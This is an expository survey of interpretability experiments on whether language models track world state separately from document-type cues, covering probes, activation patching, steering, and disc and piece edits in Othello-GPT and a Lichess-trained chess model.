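# How experiments separate tracked world state from document-type cues in language models

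## Current state, document type and last mention: three ways to predict the next word

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). In training, the network makes this prediction over an enormous body of text and is adjusted to reduce its errors. Training measures only how good the predictions are, and a network can make good predictions in more than one way. In a story, the next word often depends on what is true at that moment, such as who has the key or whether the door is open. It also depends on the kind of text, since a recipe and a ghost story use different vocabulary whatever happens in them. Often the last few words are enough to predict the next one.

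How much language models rely on the current state is an open research question. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) asked whether the models perform well only because they learn which words occur together, or whether they also represent the situations they describe. Scores on ordinary text provide little evidence either way. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) took 1,418 snapshots of models in training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared the models' predictions with three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the handful of words before it, and how close in meaning it is to its context. In the snapshot where they fit best, these measures together accounted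 for 98% of the variation in the probabilities the model gave to words. The test words came from single sentences, which contain little to keep track of. Still, a model that tracked nothing would predict text like this almost as well. To find out whether a model tracks anything, experimenters have to write texts in which the three ways of predicting the next word give different answers, or directly change what the model represents internally.

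### Two hidden variables

The first hidden variable, *d*, is the document-type latent. It is a property that stays the same throughout a sequence and that the text need never state, such as the genre, the author's skill or the rules of the game being played. A reader infers it from document-type cues. For example, TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures (games in which the player types commands and reads descriptions), prints room names between dashes and equals signs, and a reader can identify the genre from a line or two of this.

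*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of language modelling as inference about such a property. In its model of the training data, a latent "concept" is drawn at the start of each document and governs every token after it, so a good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far. In the Stanford AI Lab's account of the theory, a concept for news covers word choice, article layout and how stories relate to their topics. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) extends the range of concepts from writing style to the weights of a regression problem.

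Real models do seem to rely on such cues. The Stanford account describes experiments by Min and colleagues, who gave 12 models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters a few worked examples of a task before each question. Giving the examples random answers barely lowered accuracy. Also replacing the example inputs with unrelated news sentences lowered it by up to 16 percentage points, so the look of the examples mattered more than their correctness.

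The second hidden variable, $s_t$, is the tracked state: what is true in the described world after $t$ steps of text. Events change it according to an update rule $U$,

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the newest piece of text. In an example from Li, Nye and Andreas, a chest contains only an old key, and then comes the sentence "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions it, and a continuation in which the player takes an apple out of the chest no longer makes sense.

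Tracking state is hard because events change it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates binding, the link between an entity and a fixed attribute (this box, that object), from updating such links when something happens. For a static fact, a model can look back to where the text states it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) draws much the same contrast between retrieving earlier words and maintaining a state that changes. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are very good at retrieval.

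An ideal predictor weighs every combination of type and state by its probability given the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{d}\sum_{s_t} p(d,s_t\mid x_{1:t})\;p(x_{t+1}\mid d,s_t).$$

The first factor is a belief state, a probability distribution over the values of the hidden variables. If the text doesn't settle whether the old key fits the door, both possibilities get some probability. The sum over $s_t$ has only one term when the text gives the value of every hidden variable. The second factor gives the likely next words in a text of type *d* when the world is in state $s_t$.

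The formula makes two simplifications. It assumes that *d* and $s_t$ carry everything relevant about the past, but grammar also depends on the exact words just before, so the second factor makes most sense for a given sentence opening, such as "The chest now holds the". It also treats $U$ as independent of *d*, but when *d* includes the rules of a game, the same move can have different effects under different rules. The formula also does not describe how a network computes the prediction. A transformer keeps its whole input available and, as Mozer and colleagues point out, often postpones selecting what is relevant. It might work out the contents of the chest only when it needs them to predict the next word.

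In ordinary text, the document type *d* and the current state $s_t$ are correlated, which causes most of the experimental difficulty. The document type makes some initial states more likely, such as a key in an adventure's chest or eggs in a recipe's bowl. It also makes some events more likely. This dependence is explicit in the model of Xie and colleagues, where a concept sets the probabilities with which a document's hidden states change from token to token. The same words are also evidence about both variables. "You take the key" means that the chest no longer holds the key, and raises the probability that the text is an adventure.

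So a model could do well while ignoring events. It could use the states that are usual for the document type, $p(s_t\mid d)$, instead of the state that follows from the text. Suppose chests in text adventures hold a key 60% of the time and a spoon 1% of the time. A model that predicted "key" for every chest would often be right. The recency shortcut uses neither the state nor the document type. It predicts the most recently mentioned suitable word, which also often works because writers tend to mention a thing when something happens to it.

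### One chest, three answers

Here is a text on which the three routes part:

*The chest holds a spoon and an apple. You take the apple. The chest now holds the ...*

The current state predicts "spoon" as the next word. The genre predicts "key", because readers expect to find one in a chest in this kind of game, although this text hasn't mentioned a key. The last mention predicts "apple". A model that puts most of its probability on "spoon" is therefore not simply matching the genre or repeating the last object mentioned.

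Small changes to the wording destroy this property.

| Text before "The chest now holds the ..." | Current state | Genre | Last mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chest holds a spoon and an apple. You take the apple. | spoon | key | apple |
| The chest holds a key and an apple. You take the apple. | key | key | apple |
| The chest holds an apple. You take the apple and put a spoon in its place. | spoon | key | spoon |

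In the second text, "key" is correct, but a model that skipped the first two sentences and knew only the genre would also predict it. In the third, "spoon" is correct, but a model could get it right by repeating the last object mentioned. Neither answer shows that the model tracks the current state, and a model that can't do so could still score very high on a test set made mostly of such texts.

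Even with the first text, a model could pass by naming the least-mentioned object, because the spoon is the only object mentioned just once. Adding the sentence "You put the apple back and take the spoon" blocks this shortcut. The chest now holds the apple, which the text has mentioned three times, while the spoon is both the least-mentioned and the last-mentioned object. In principle, this process has no end, because each new text rules out only the shortcuts that its author has thought of.

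Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, proposed four rules for building tests that address this problem. States should not follow patterns that are common in training data, such as eggs ending up in a bowl. No single word or phrase should reveal the state, as "drain the fourth beaker" does, because the beaker is then empty whatever was in it before. Any examples or training data that the model sees before the test should share little vocabulary with it, and should not let the model pass by filling slots in a familiar pattern.

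Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, ran a behavioural test using short stories about people tidying a room and moving objects between a box, a bag, a drawer and a basket. They compared the probability that a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family of models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Human readers scored 79.3% on a forced-choice version. To test whether word associations helped the models, they replaced the objects with invented words ("pothlard" for "postcard") and with absurd ones (a volcano, happiness). Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points, which is strong evidence against prediction from document type. They also asked about objects at different points in the story, so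 that a model naming the last location mentioned would often be wrong.

But a narrower explanation based on recency remains possible. In the example stories printed in the paper, the right answer is always the last place named with the object in question. If Lila moves the bookmark from the bag to the drawer, the drawer is both the last place named with the bookmark and its current location. A model could therefore attend to the latest sentence about the bookmark and copy the last place from it, with no record of anything else in the room. Drożdż and Heilbron themselves say that a test of outputs cannot identify the algorithm that produced them. Identifying it requires examining the model's internal computation.

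### Reading and overwriting a model's internal vectors

At each token position, a transformer holds a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Layers also copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "holds the" can contain information about the apple mentioned many words earlier. If a model has a record of the chest's contents and uses it, the record has to appear in these vectors at some layer and position, so they are the natural place to look for it and to intervene.

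A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the vectors. The experimenter runs the model on many texts with known states, collects the vectors, and trains the probe to predict, for instance, whether the chest holds a spoon. The probe is usually linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and compares the result with a threshold. The experimenter keeps it simple so that it cannot track the state itself, then tests it on texts that were not used in training.

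High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) state in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that later layers may ignore what a probe can find. The information may also be present without the model having learned it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography and social relations. They count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. One of their examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the writer's sentiment. Sentiment is a document-type latent, and it could be read from the unit with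 great accuracy, but a later paper questioned what part the unit plays in the network's predictions, and this remains unsettled.

A probe can also score well without detecting tracked state. Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes to recover the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid after each of a series of instructions, and the probes got 75 to 76% of the beakers entirely right. Kim and Schuster found that the beaker still had its original contents in 62.7% of the cases and was empty in another 24.9%, where an instruction like "drain" could be enough to predict the answer. The probe's accuracy was only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of cases, so the overall score was almost no evidence of tracking.

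Balanced data can remove the correlation between setting and state that a probe might exploit. For a probing test on TextWorld, *SelfIE* (2024) balanced its examples so that a linear probe given only the entity (such as a wooden door) or only the context could do no better than guess whether the state was "open" or "closed". Testing whether the model uses the state information still requires an intervention.

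Activation patching is one such intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, takes internal vectors from one run (the donor) and writes them over the corresponding vectors in the other (the recipient), and then lets the recipient run continue. Take "You take the apple" as the donor and "You take the spoon" as the recipient. Left alone, a model that tracks the chest would answer "spoon" for the first and "apple" for the second. If a patch at some layer and position turns the recipient's answer into "spoon", the patched vectors carried something on which the answer depends. Li, Guo and Andreas measure the effect on a scale. With $\mathrm{LD} = \log p(\text{spoon}) - \log p(\text{apple})$, the normalized logit difference is

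$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

The score is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it moves the answer all the way to the donor's. If LD is 3 in the donor, −3 in the recipient and 1.5 after the patch, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The score doesn't identify what information the patched vectors carried, and they may hold much besides the contents of the chest.

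In steering, the experimenter finds a direction $v$ that represents some property and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike patching, this requires no donor run. The direction can come from the weights of a probe, or from the average difference between vectors from two sets of texts, such as adventures and shopping lists. Steering is more selective than patching because it changes only the component of $h$ along $v$. But it isolates the intended property only if $v$ represents that property and not something correlated with it. A direction for "the chest holds a key", computed from ordinary adventures, might largely represent "this is an adventure".

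### Changing one variable and holding the other

To tell a tracked state from a document-type latent, researchers would need to change each one while holding the other fixed. Changing the state should affect only the predictions that depend on it. Changing the document type should affect the style or the rules, but not the facts.

For the chest, the first half means an edit that makes the model represent the chest as holding the apple instead of the spoon. Both "The chest now holds the" and "You reach into the chest and take the" should then continue with "apple", but the way the game prints the name of the next room should not change. The second half means an edit that turns the adventure into, say, the inventory of a house clearance. The tone and layout should change, perhaps drastically, but the chest should still hold a spoon. In the formula $p(x_{t+1}\mid d,s_t)$, the first edit changes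 only $s_t$ and the second changes only *d*.

Rewriting the text only partly separates current state from document type, though many experiments depend on it. New words change the whole joint distribution $p(d,s_t\mid x_{1:t})$ over document type $d$ and current state $s_t$. If the chest holds a spoon instead of a key, an ideal reader would change its belief about the contents and also become slightly less confident that the text is an adventure. An edit inside the model can, at least in principle, change one variable without changing the other.

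Failed edits are informative too. If the state edit also changes the style, the edited vectors encoded genre as well as the chest's contents. If the genre edit makes the model predict a key instead of a spoon, what looked like a record of the chest's contents was at least partly an expectation about what chests usually contain. If a state edit changes nothing, the probe may have found information that the model does not use. Alternatively, later layers may be getting the state from the words "You take the apple", at positions that the edit did not change.

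If *d* is the rulebook of a game, changing it partway through should leave the pieces where they are but alter which moves are legal next and what those moves do. "The facts should stay" therefore applies to the state already reached, and later states may well differ. To check any of this, an experimenter needs to know the true state after every step and the correct predictions for a state the text never described. A short program can compute both for a board game, whereas stories require laborious annotation.

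## Flipping a piece on an Othello model's internal board

The board game Othello meets both needs, even for arrangements of discs that no game could produce. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. The record of a game is a list of squares, such as F4 or D6, and doesn't mention the discs that turn over. A disc may change colour many times, and a reader has to work out its present colour from the moves.

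The simplest recency shortcut, repeating the last square mentioned, also fails on game records like these. Players cannot move to an occupied square, so each square appears at most once in a game, and a repeated move would always be illegal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million games played with random legal moves. It has eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicates which squares are neighbours, or that there is a board at all. On games outside the training data, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorised games do not explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, one of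 the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To look for a board inside the model, the researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the vector at the latest move. Linear probes did badly, always getting at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on an untrained model.

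### Changing the colour of one disc

Li and colleagues then changed the colour of a disc in the internal board representation to see whether the model's predicted moves would change to match.

1. Run the model on part of a game and read its board, $B$, with the probes.
2. Choose a disc, say a white one on E6, and set the target board $B'$, which differs from $B$ only in that this disc is black.
3. At one of the middle layers, take the vector $x$ at the last move and change it in small steps until the probe classifies E6 as black.
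4. Put the changed vector back, let the model compute the next layer from it, and repeat step 3 there. Continue in this way up to the last layer, which produces the predictions.

The small steps in the third stage are steps of gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's prediction of the board, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ measures how far that prediction is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The edit uses the same method as training a probe, but it adjusts $x$ instead of the probe's weights $\theta$.

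To score an edit, Li and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on $B'$. If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves, then counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors to the count.

The researchers ran 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach. Scored against the edited boards, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, or about one error for every eight boards. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. For example, the board always holds four black discs and one white one after Black's first move, so flipping any of the five gives an impossible position.

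The impossible boards, which no legal game can reach, test a rival explanation that the model stores a vast number of games and continues a new one by finding a similar stored game. If so, an edit that produces a reachable board might work by making the vector resemble one from a different game, whose moves the model would then output. No such game exists for an impossible board, but the edits still worked, with fewer errors than for reachable boards.

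But a model that had memorised lines of squares, rather than whole games, could also pass this test. Whether a move is legal depends on single lines, and an unreachable board can consist entirely of lines that are common in ordinary games. Such a model would therefore do well on both sets of boards. The experiment also scored only the next move, so it provides evidence about how the model uses its current board, but little about whether later moves would build on the flipped disc.

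The edit might also disturb squares other than its target, since one vector of 512 numbers encodes all 64. Li and colleagues tried penalizing any change in the probes' readings of the other squares. The average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 depending on the penalty's weight, compared with 0.22 for the same edit without the penalty, so it brought no clear benefit.

### Why one layer is not enough

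The fourth step repeats the edit at every later layer because those layers can undo a single edit. The edit changes only the vector at the last move. The vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the game as it was actually played, and at the next layer, attention (the mechanism that copies information between positions) brings some of this into the last position. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but by the sixth the probe showed its old colour again. They flipped it again at each layer, and after a few repetitions the new colour stayed.

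Editing the last five of the eight layers gave the best results. Before those layers, the model has no reliable board to edit. An edit that starts much later still changes the board that the probes decode, but leaves the model too few layers to turn the new board into new moves. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a more general reason for editing several layers. All the layers share the residual stream, so a representation may need to be changed at several layers even if a probe can read it at one.

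Single-layer edits do sometimes work. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) ran the model on a game, then edited its vector at one layer so that the probe read the board that a different possible last move would have produced. They measured how closely the model's scores for all squares then resembled its scores after that other move. Over 50 games, the edits had the most effect in the middle layers and early in the game. Probes read the board with about 99.5% accuracy in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, apparently because the model had already finished using the board.

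Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer model. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read a fairly accurate board from it, but editing that board did not affect its predictions. They conclude that shallow models do not use the board they represent. That may be right, but the edit came after the model's only layer, so no later layer could turn the new board into moves. The edit would probably have failed even if the model had used a board within that layer. A four-layer model gave results much like the eight-layer model's.

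### From black and white to mine and yours

The linear probes in the first experiment failed because the pieces were labelled by colour, as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% that larger probes reached with the black and white labels.

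For anyone who knows whose turn it is, both sets of labels contain the same information. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $q$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then $m=cq$ is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and it follows that

$$c=mq.$$

If the model's vector stores $m$ along some direction, a probe for black and white has to multiply $m$ by $q$. The larger probes could do this, but a linear probe cannot, because it only computes a weighted sum. A linear probe can still tell empty squares from filled ones. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised these and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%, close to what the linear probes scored.

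The change of labels showed that the model stores the discs in a simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought, though it revealed nothing new about which discs the model tracks. It also removed the suspicion that their larger probes had computed part of the board state themselves. The "mine" and "yours" coding suits the game, too. A move is legal if a line of your discs ends in one of mine, whichever player is moving, whereas a model that used black and white would need two versions of this rule. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found further evidence for this coding in attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) that attend only to one player's moves. Because the labels depend on whose turn it is, the stored value of a disc that is not flipped still switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn.

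With linear probes, the edit no longer needs gradient descent. It becomes a case of steering:

$$x' = x+\alpha p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for one square and one label. To turn an opponent's disc on E6 into the current player's, the experimenter adds the direction for "E6 is mine". To remove the disc, the experimenter adds the direction for "E6 is empty". Nanda and colleagues scored these edits in the same way as Li and colleagues had.

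| Edit by vector addition or subtraction | Average error without the edit | Average error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Flip a disc in the second half of the game | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Cancel the capture of a disc by the latest move | 1.686 | 0.486 |

For flips, the simple addition does as well as gradient descent, which had an error of 0.12. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024), a student replication, also reports near-perfect edits with linear directions. Nanda and colleagues again had to edit enough layers for the edit to work. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the model may repair itself, as other researchers have observed in language models after similar interventions.

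Erasing gives the lowest error in the table, but it is weaker evidence of tracking than flipping. Apart from the four in the centre, a square is empty until its name appears in the record, so emptiness can be read straight from the input and changes only when a move fills the square. A disc's colour, however, depends on every later capture. The probe's "empty" direction is close to the opposite of the signal that the first attention heads write when a square's name appears, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this representation of emptiness does not count as learned.

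The experiment in the last row comes closest to editing the effect of an event. Besides the board, the model represents which discs the latest move turned over, and Nanda and colleagues subtracted that signal for one of those discs. If the model uses the signal, its predictions should then fit a board on which that disc kept its old colour. The error fell by about 70%, which suggests the model uses the signal, though less completely than it uses the colours.

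### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT cannot track a whole game the way a person does, by applying each move to the board left by the previous one. Each update would need the result of the one before, so a transformer would need as many layers as the game has moves, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board in some other way.

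*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report, proposed that the model applies many small rules, each covering a few squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an example from the report. When the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron (a single unit within a layer) pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it. The objection is that if the whole model works like this, it may hold no board at all, only many separate rules whose combined output a probe can assemble into one.

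Singh and colleagues looked for such rules throughout the model. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron responds. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then picked a pattern that makes a square legal, such as a certain diagonal, and set the neurons for that pattern to zero. Outside the 16 central squares, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same square legal. This suggests that the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms that they missed.

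These findings still leave room for an internal board. The questions in the trees are mostly about the board ("is D1 theirs?", "is E2 mine?"), and trees given the model's own board, as read by probes, did about as well as trees given the true one. A rule that checks whether a diagonal makes a move legal needs the discs' colours as input. According to Singh and colleagues, the first five layers seem to build a board spread over many units, and the sixth and seventh apply rules to it. Nanda had proposed a similar division in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, with many early circuits that together compute one board and many late circuits that each use it. The flip edits fit this well. Flipping a disc changes the legality of about two squares on average, and adding one direction to the vector corrects nearly all of the affected predictions together. That would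 be surprising if each move had its own record of the discs around it.

There is more dispute about how the early layers compute the board. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that attention roughly copies each disc's colour from earlier moves. He also proposed, tested and disproved a theory of how the model works out which discs turn over, and he takes this result as mild evidence against the claim that single neurons carry out the rules. A commenter on the 2024 report defends the model differently, arguing that many local rules may be close to the best method available to a transformer of this design. If so, the finding that Othello-GPT uses local rules would be more informative about transformers than about whether the model has a board.

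The end of the game is harder to reconcile with the model using a single internal board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the model's leading moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move on, the moves were often legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this grew more common as the game went on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Few empty squares are left late in the game, and most of them are legal moves, so the model may be able to choose well enough without the board, perhaps by checking whether an empty square has the right sort of neighbours.

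Flips in this half of the game still changed the predictions, with an error of 0.112, as the table shows. The most likely explanation is that the model has more than one way to predict late moves and that the board still contributes. Correct play late in a game is therefore poor evidence that the model is using its board, and a successful edit does not show that it uses only the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise describe Othello-GPT as a model that has an internal board and also relies on various brittle heuristics.

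Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to strengthen the case that Othello models represent the board internally, without using probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to another's. On random games, the mapped vectors had cosine similarities of 73 to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work because, in their view, it shows that models with different designs learn a common representation of the game.

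This conclusion is hard to accept because the comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games. With that many games of random play, their top move was illegal 24 to 38% of the time, so the models did not share an accurate board. Their vectors could be similar because they all encode which squares have appeared in the record, or because they all learned the same local rules. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the models' internal states, so their results cannot show which shared features affect the predictions, which is the question in dispute. Training on the full dataset did bring the rate of illegal moves below 0.1% in every model, but errors rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of planning ahead. That explanation is puzzling, because a game plus one more legal move is just another game to continue,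 and a model with a good board should find the second move about as easy as the first.

### Only one kind of game

Othello-GPT's training games all follow the same rules, and the same random process chose every move. The document-type latent $d$ therefore has a single value. The moves also determine the board completely, so there is no uncertainty about $s_t$, and the formula for an ideal predictor shrinks to

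$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=p(x_{t+1}\mid s_t),$$

which gives each legal move the same probability and every other move none. There is no genre, no skilled or unskilled player and no house style from which a model could guess the next move. This makes the flip edits easy to interpret, since their success cannot come from changing the document type by accident.

The model still has a weaker cue in how far the game has gone. Edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal late in a game, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* identifies neurons that respond to the move number regardless of which moves were played. But this cue can't account for the new predictions, because the edit changes only the disc and not the length of the game.

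The experiment cannot show whether a model keeps its record of the state separate from its record of the document type, because Othello-GPT has only one document type to represent. Li and colleagues also trained a second model on about 140,000 games from human championships, where the players' skill and strategy affect which moves are likely. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and probes read its board less accurately than that of the model trained on random games, with an error of 9.4% at best. They also measured how much each square influenced the top prediction. The model trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that make the move legal, while the championship model also depended on many others. This is consistent with the championship model having learned something about good play. But the measurements changed only discs, not the players' skill. Changing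 skill would take a separate edit, like those researchers have since made in chess models, and testing a change of rules would take a model trained on games with several rule sets.

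## Board position and player strength in a chess model

In records of human chess games, the position changes with every move, while the players' strength is a document-type latent, like the game rules that *MetaOthello* (2026) varies. The list of moves gives neither directly. In an early experiment of this kind, Karvonen edited one model's internal representations of both the position and the players' strength (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, 2024).

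Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their linear edits on an Othello model trained on human games, which gave some reason to expect that such edits would fail on a chess model too. He suspected that the Othello model had seen too few games, so he downloaded 120 times as many, 16 million, from Lichess, a public chess site. He trained two transformers on them, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and were given neither the board nor the rules. The larger model played legal moves 99.8% of the time. All of the 100 games he sampled from it had departed from every training game by the tenth turn, so it was not reciting games from memory.

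### Probing for the position and the players' strength

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to distinguish 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. On new games, the best probes for the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. The untrained network probably scores this high because many squares are empty and many pieces stay where they started. At 99.6% accuracy, the probes misclassify about one square in every four board positions.

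Karvonen measured strength by Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. A probe that predicted White's exact rating was off by 150 points on average. That is not very impressive, since most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Karvonen therefore gave the probe an easier question with a clearer answer, whether the player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. Between turns 25 and 35 of a game, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

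This result alone doesn't show that the model represents strength separately from the board. Strong and weak players tend to reach different positions, so a probe could predict strength from the position. The board probes are most accurate at about the twelfth of the 16 layers and the strength probe is most accurate at the last, which suggests some separation. Karvonen guesses that the model works out the position and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' strength, and at the end uses that estimate to choose among the moves.

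### Deleting a piece

For the board edit, Karvonen found the model's most likely next move and the piece that would make it, say a white pawn on C2. He then removed that pawn from the board and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream at several layers. He left the text unchanged, so its moves still implied a pawn on C2. He sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether each was legal with the pawn and without it. He repeated this for 5,000 positions. Deleting a random piece would have been a weak test, because most of the moves the model was already likely to make would have stayed legal.

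| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the modified board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% could mean that the edit deleted the pawn from the model's representation of the board, or only that it stopped the model from moving the piece on C2. In the second case, the model would still represent the pawn but would choose other moves. Nearly all of those are legal whether or not the pawn is there, so the model would also score well on the modified board.

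Checking the model's moves against the original board helps show whether the edit removed the pawn from the model's tracked board or only suppressed moves from C2. If it only suppressed those moves, about 99.9% of the remaining moves should still be legal on the original board, but only 85.4% were. Karvonen attributes the drop to moves onto occupied squares. For example, the edited model might move its queen from D3 to C2, which is legal only if its own pawn is no longer there.

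The two percentages also limit how common such moves can be. Let $a$ be the percentage of edited moves that are legal only on the modified board, $b$ the percentage legal on both boards, $c$ the percentage legal only on the original, and $e$ the percentage legal on neither. Then

$$a+b=92.0,\qquad b+c=85.4,\qquad a+b+c+e=100,$$

and it follows that

$$a=6.6+c=14.6-e.$$

None of these can be negative, so between 6.6% and 14.6% of the edited model's moves are legal only if the piece is gone. Without the edit, the figure is at most 0.1%. Suppression does not explain this increase, because it would not make the model produce moves that require C2 to be empty.

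Another kind of edit leaves the moving piece alone and changes the pieces around it. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) describes one such edit to a 12-layer model trained on Lichess games. White has a pawn on E4 that can capture a black pawn on D5, and the model gives this capture 75.8% of its probability. The edit moves the black pawn on D5 back to D7 and another black pawn from E7 to E5, so White's pawn has nothing to capture and no free square in front of it. After the edit, the model gives moves by the E4 pawn almost no probability and favours the pawn on D2 instead. Although this is a single example, it is hard to explain as suppression, because the edit didn't touch the direction for E4. The model must have been using the positions of the black pawns to decide whether the white one could move.

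### Deletion or damage

A more serious alternative explanation is that the edit damages the model's representation of the whole board. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on C2, the probes also showed the other white pawns less distinctly. If the model represents its own pawns less clearly, it might move pieces onto any of them, which would also lower the score on the original board. Editing only the first layer of the 8-layer model did harm its play, reducing the share of moves that were legal on the modified board from 41.0% with no edit to 7.7%.

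After the edit, 14.6% of the model's moves are illegal on the original board, but at least 45% of those (6.6 percentage points) are legal once the piece is removed. Damage to the model's representation of the whole board can't easily account for so many. Most illegal moves caused by such damage should be illegal with or without the piece, because removing it vacates only one square and the player can have up to 15 other pieces blocking moves. Damage may well account for part of the 8.0% of moves that are illegal on the modified board, although some of those may be moves by the deleted piece itself.

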